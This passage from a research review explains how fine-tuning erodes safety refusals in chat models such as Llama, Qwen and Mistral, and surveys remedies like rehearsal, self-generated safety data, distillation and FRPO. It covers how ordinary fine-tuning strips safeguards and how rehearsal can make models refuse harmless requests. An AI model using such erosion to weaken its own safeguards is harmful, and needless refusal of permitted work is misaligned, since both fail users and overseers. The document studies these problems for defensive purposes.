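The summaries stayed as good as before, with scores changing by at most 0.3 points, so the models did not get these low rates by refusing everything. In a related experiment, a Llama 2 model repaired in the same way scored as well as before on a general test of open-ended questions. One refusal can't teach a model which of several hundred requests are harmful, so the models must have been able to tell already. This is perhaps the best evidence that models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning, although that ability might come from pretraining rather than safety training.

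Guo and colleagues' recovery results are harder to interpret. Their general benchmarks score a model's choice among fixed options, so they wouldn't reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues did see a model reject ordinary questions when they applied their safety correction directly to its weights and made it too strong.

Fast recovery resembles the savings seen in small networks, but calling it savings requires a comparison with first learning. Comparing the ten examples with 256 or 10,000 isn't enough, because Guo and colleagues chose those larger numbers, which were not the fewest that would have worked. The missing control is a model that can follow instructions but has never had safety training, given the same ten examples. If it learned to refuse just as quickly, we could infer little from the recovery about what had survived. Hetherington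 and Seidenberg's arithmetic network had this problem, since it relearned its old sums quickly but at first did about as well on new ones.

Some of the recovery may be new learning. After the single safety example, all three of Zhang and colleagues' models refused more than they had before fine-tuning, for each of the three harmless datasets. If the example had only uncovered the old behaviour, refusals should have risen no higher than their original level.

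Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without changing any weights, by making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They reasoned that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must still be in the model.

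But the phrase also reduces harmful answers from models that never had safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) began the pretrained Llama-2-7B's answers with several different refusal openings. Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they just refused, and a model learns that pattern from ordinary text. The prefix result alone therefore doesn't show that trained refusals survived.

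The difference between Guo's two Llama versions is more informative, because both had the same pretraining and the same 100 Alpaca examples. With the prefix, one answered about a third of the harmful prompts and the other almost none. Pretraining can't explain that gap. The larger amount of safety training seems to have had a lasting effect that the ordinary attack success rate only partly measures.

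### Where LoRA and sharpness-aware training stop helping

Guo and colleagues tried two gentler ways to fine-tune, LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). ASAM computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 100 | ASAM, 5,000 | Full, 5,000 |
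|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 2.4% | 44.8% | 63.3% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 extra | 24.5% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra | 11.0% | 31.2% | 42.1% | 49.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 4.5% | 9.1% | 32.7% | 60.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 extra | 0.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 52.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra | 2.5% | 16.7% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 57.6% |

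At 100 examples, LoRA prevented most of the damage. ASAM helped Qwen considerably and Llama only a little. By 5,000 examples, both methods were less effective in nearly every model, though LoRA still did less harm than full fine-tuning, especially in Qwen.

Guo and colleagues attribute the early protection to reduced sharpness near the output. Another possible explanation is that LoRA had hardly changed the model yet. Training on 100 examples in batches of 32 took about 20 updates, and MMLU scores barely moved except in the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, where they rose by about two points. Comparing models at equal performance on the new data would distinguish between the two explanations. It also isn't clear why ASAM should protect refusals. It favors weights where the *new* task's loss is flat, but the loss on refusals could still be steep there.

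Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples damaged general knowledge as well as refusals, reducing Llama's MMLU score to between 28% and 31%, close to guessing. Retraining on 50 safety examples restored refusals but raised the MMLU score by two points at most. This fits the view that a refusal is a simple output habit, easily lost and retaught.

### A smooth decline and an unpredictable failure

An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not how close each answer was to going the other way. A small experiment posted on LessWrong in 2026 tracked this margin during training. Its author, a self-described outsider to the field, used a tiny transformer with a hand-made refusal behaviour, so the results provide little direct evidence about Llama or Qwen. The author taught the network an ordinary skill and the refusal behaviour, then trained it on an unrelated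 task in three runs that differed only in their random seeds.

The refusal margin started at about 10 and fell smoothly in all three runs, halving every 40 to 150 steps. The refusals failed at step 210 in one run, 300 in another and 2,000 in the third. A second version of the test, with predictions registered in advance, gave a similar spread (160, 260 and 1,200).

A smooth decline could end so erratically because a margin that shrinks by halving never reaches zero on its own. If a margin of 10 halves every 100 steps, it is 1.25 after 300 steps and about 0.3 after 500. A small fluctuation has to push it below zero, and when that happens is largely luck. In a real model, two fine-tuning runs with the same test results could therefore be at very different distances from failure.

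When the new task used a separate vocabulary, the margin fell by only about 36% and refusals failed in just one of the three runs. But the ordinary skill deteriorated as fast as before, even though less overlap in vocabulary should have slowed the decline. The author suggests that the two tasks may still have relied on the same deeper circuit.

In this network, accuracy on the ordinary skill dropped below 90% within 20 steps, long before any refusal failed. Guo and colleagues found the reverse. The author thinks the difference comes from how firmly the network had learned each behaviour, not from what the behaviour was. The gradient for refusals had a length of about 0.0002, some 300 times smaller than for the skill. Refusals still failed in all three runs despite this tiny gradient, which is a small example of the blind spot described in the first section.

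## Rehearsal: mixing refusals into fine-tuning

Rehearsal is the simplest remedy for catastrophic forgetting. It counteracts forgetting as it happens, without changing the overlap between old and new material. For a chat model, it means mixing harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the fine-tuning data.

In the single-output case from the first section, suppose every step trains on both the old item and the new one. The old output then changes by

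$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,\big(e_{\text{new}}\, h_{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{new}} + e_{\text{old}}\, \|h_{\text{old}}\|^2\big)$$

The first term is the interference. For a given error on the new item, it is as large as it was without rehearsal. The second term is the correction, which starts at zero because the old item has no error yet, and grows as the old output drifts from its target.

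With the numbers from that section (a cosine of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1), the old output falls from 1 to 0.75 over the first 11 steps, then returns to 0.9 by about step 40. Training on the new item alone would have left it at 0.4. If the old item is weighted only a tenth as much as the new one, the old output falls to 0.51 and takes nearly 300 steps to get back to 0.9. A small share of old examples can therefore be enough to restore the old output eventually, but a short fine-tuning run might end before it recovers.

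### Old examples that the network makes up

In the iris experiment, Robins trained the network on each new flower alongside five old ones, which he redrew at random for every pass through the data. He stopped training as soon as the network had learned the new flower, even if it hadn't fully relearned the old ones. This was still enough to prevent forgetting, so he concluded that rehearsal should cover many old examples but doesn't need to retrain the network fully on each one.

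Rehearsal needs the old examples, which may no longer be available. In 1995 Robins proposed a substitute called pseudorehearsal. Before learning each new item, the network receives random inputs, and its own outputs become the targets for them. These pairs then stand in for the old items. When the network had 128 such pairs to draw on, its error on the original irises after learning the twentieth new flower was about 2% of the error without rehearsal. Random inputs sample the function the network has learned, and relearning those samples holds most of the function in place while the new item changes it locally. The method works less well if the network has fitted its old data with a noisy function, because the samples then preserve little of the data's structure.

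The brain may also mix old and new material as it learns. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this by proposing that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and later reinstates them in the neocortex, which changes a little each time. The argument draws on artificial neural networks, which learn the structure in a set of items if training on each item is gradual and interleaved with the others. In this account, the brain repeats new memories among other experiences, whereas Robins's network repeats old items as it learns new ones.

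The theory also includes French's remedy of reducing overlap. The hippocampus uses sparse, well-separated patterns, so it can learn quickly without much interference, while the neocortex uses overlapping patterns and depends on interleaving.

### Does it matter which training comes last?

Developers usually train on one task after another instead of interleaving them. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested how training order affects Llama 2 7B. It paired three ordinary question-answering tasks with three safety tasks: spotting toxic statements, answering questions that invite social bias, and responding gracefully to criticism in a dialogue. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, and the model was trained on each pair in both orders.

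In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more accuracy when it was trained first than the ordinary task did when the order was reversed. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for ordinary ones. Part of that gap comes from the starting scores. The safety tasks began above 90%, while CommonsenseQA 2.0, a yes-or-no test on which guessing scores 50%, began at about 61%. After training on toxic statements, it fell to 52%, so a loss of only nine points removed most of the model's margin over guessing.

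The loss was also uneven. Ung and colleagues defined biased forgetting as the extra loss for one demographic group $g$:

$$\text{biased forgetting}_g = \text{loss of accuracy for group } g - \text{overall loss of accuracy}$$

The largest gap between the overall loss and the loss for a single group was 10 points. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on toxic statements fell by 38 points overall and by 48 points for statements about Muslims, the group with the largest loss after all three ordinary tasks. A model's average score can therefore hide a larger loss for some of the groups it was meant to protect.

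Retraining on a random 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy. This retraining was a third stage, after the damage, so it is closer to the recovery experiments in the previous section than to rehearsal.

None of these tasks tested refusals. Ung's group avoided the chat version of Llama 2 because refusals could have complicated the results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, have since fine-tuned chat models on three harmless tasks (completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. On average across orders, both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered more harmful requests than before fine-tuning, and much of the variation between orders appeared after the last task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured only overall rates, so their result isn't evidence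 for or against the uneven loss across groups.

### How many refusals, and which ones?

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* which safety examples are worth adding to fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. A trained scorer rated the harmfulness of answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 4.

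They first sorted the pool by whether each example refuses a harmful request, answers a harmful request safely, refuses a harmless request, or answers a harmless one. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests helped most. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, therefore picks only these refusals and spreads them across categories of harm. The best-tested version takes equal numbers from each category. The table compares this version with random selection from the pool, and its attack success rates come from a separate set of prompts.

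| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

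Careful selection helps most with 100 to 150 examples and hardly matters by 500. The number of examples has a much larger effect than how they are chosen. The headline result, a 41% fall in harmfulness, comes from another version of the method with 100 added examples, or 0.5% of the training data (the abstract's 0.05% looks like a mistake). It was a single run, and the same version did slightly worse with 150 examples, so the exact figure is probably partly due to chance.

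It's also unclear how much forgetting the main experiment involved. Pham and colleagues seem to have started from the version of Llama 2 without chat training, which had few refusals to lose, so the table may mostly show how quickly a model learns to refuse. But they repeated the comparison on chat models, including Llama 3's, and balanced refusals again worked better. Hsiung's Llama models, which had refusals to lose, also ended up less harmful when the Alpaca data included a little safety data.

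### Pseudorehearsal for a chat model

Anyone who fine-tunes a chat model is usually in the position that Robins described, without access to the original safety data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had the model write the missing examples itself. It generates requests on safety-related topics and answers them. A second model then flags the unsafe answers, and the method replaces those with safe ones. These examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. If $r$ is their share, the training loss is

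$$L = L_{\text{new task}} + \frac{r}{1-r}\, L_{\text{generated}}$$

At 10%, the second term has a weight of 0.11, close to the 0.1 in the two-item example. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks such as school mathematics and medical questions.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails data | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
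| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Mixing the wrong safety data into fine-tuning can be worse than mixing in none. Adding examples from BeaverTails made three of the four models much more harmful, possibly because many of its safe answers aren't refusals. When Pham and colleagues rewrote BeaverTails answers as refusals, attack success fell at every sample size.

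OLMo 2's developers published its original safety data, so that data can be tested directly. Mixing it into fine-tuning gave 0.6%, about the same as mixing in the model's own examples, though there was little damage to prevent. Task accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

Fang and colleagues' method goes beyond pseudorehearsal. Robins used the network's own outputs as training targets, including its mistakes. Fang and colleagues corrected the mistakes and aimed to make the corrected examples half of the safety data. Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers on one set of prompts fell from 10.5% to below 1% while it learned mathematics, so it was learning to refuse requests it had not refused before.

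### The cost in false refusals

Rehearsing refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests too, and Pham and colleagues found that this happened more often as they added safety examples. Fang and colleagues measured only unsafe answers and task accuracy, so they could have missed the same problem with their method.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the downside and traced it to one part of rehearsal. They added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests that were worded to look suspicious with helpful answers. They tested two ways of using the examples, separately and together. Supervised exposure trains the model to produce the supplied responses. Distillation penalizes any change from the scores that the original model gave each possible next token, which is closer to what Robins did.

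| Mistral 7B, compared with the original model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised exposure | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Distillation | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Exposure made the model safer, but it also made it refuse far too many of the requests in this test, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. It also did far more than preserve old behaviour. The rate at which Mistral answered harmful requests fell by 51 points, so the original model must have answered more than half of them. Distillation kept the model close to its original behaviour, as a remedy for forgetting should, but this also preserves the faults of a badly trained model. Llama showed the same contrast. Using both signals reduced the false refusals but lost some of the safety gain on Mistral. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so someone who checked only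 those would have missed the problem.

Adding more harmless examples to safety training may reduce needless refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on a model with 8 billion weights, using one suspicious-looking but harmless request for every harmful one. Refusals of plainly harmless requests fell from 32–36% to 14–17%, but attack success rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

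### Why success doesn't identify the cause

Rehearsal works, as it should if overlap causes the loss of refusals. But it would also work if the cause were a general habit of answering or thin safety training, because adding refusals to the data trains the model to keep refusing in any of these cases. The correction term in the formula depends on the old item's error, regardless of what caused it.

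The internal evidence is also inconclusive. The well-separated patterns in Robins's network fit the overlap account, but the separation could as easily be a result of successful rehearsal as its cause. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in a model's hidden states. On Mistral, exposure turned this direction further from its original position than distillation did, yet the model refused more. On Llama, most refusals survived even when the researchers removed the direction altogether. Rehearsal can evidently preserve a behaviour while changing how the network produces it, though they examined only one direction, from a single layer.

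Measuring how well each rehearsed refusal protects other refusals would be more informative. If overlap is responsible, protection should be strongest for requests that the model represents similarly, and covering more kinds of harm should help. Pham's results support this only weakly. With 150 examples, balancing the categories without selecting for refusals lowered the harm score from 1.48 to 1.32, but with 100 it made almost no difference (1.84 and 1.82). A random sample probably covers most categories anyway. The single refusal that restored three models in the previous section suggests instead that there is a general switch between answering and refusing.

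### Training refusals to withstand later change

Rehearsal protects refusals only if whoever fine-tunes the model bothers to do it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to build the protection in beforehand. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the model's answers. Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward that any nearby model could have, where "nearby" means that its answer probabilities differ by no more than a set amount. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, this works out as maximizing

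$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

for each prompt, where $r$ is an answer's reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means more caution. Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.9 for every answer, and another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are equal. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45, because a small shift in its probabilities could make the bad answer common.

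Sabbaghi and colleagues used FRPO to train Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained matching models with GRPO, a standard method. Before fine-tuning, the FRPO and GRPO versions were about equally safe. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or school mathematics, the FRPO versions of both models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO versions, and their answers were less harmful. With mathematics, the advantage was larger for Mistral than for Qwen, although Mistral's refusals still declined, more slowly than with GRPO.

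The FRPO models kept their refusals and still learned the new task. After the mathematics training, Mistral scored 56.2% on that task with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. FRPO can also preserve abilities other than refusal. A Qwen model that had learned competition mathematics with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after training on code, while one that had learned with the best setting of FRPO fell only to 64.5%. Both versions learned to code equally well.

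FRPO prepares a model only for changes up to the size its developer planned for. For very small changes, the model trained with GRPO kept the higher safety reward, because GRPO had optimized the average. Rehearsal also still helps a model trained with FRPO. When Sabbaghi's group had the model write new answers to 5% of the safety prompts and mixed these into the mathematics data, the FRPO model kept more of its safety reward than it did without them.
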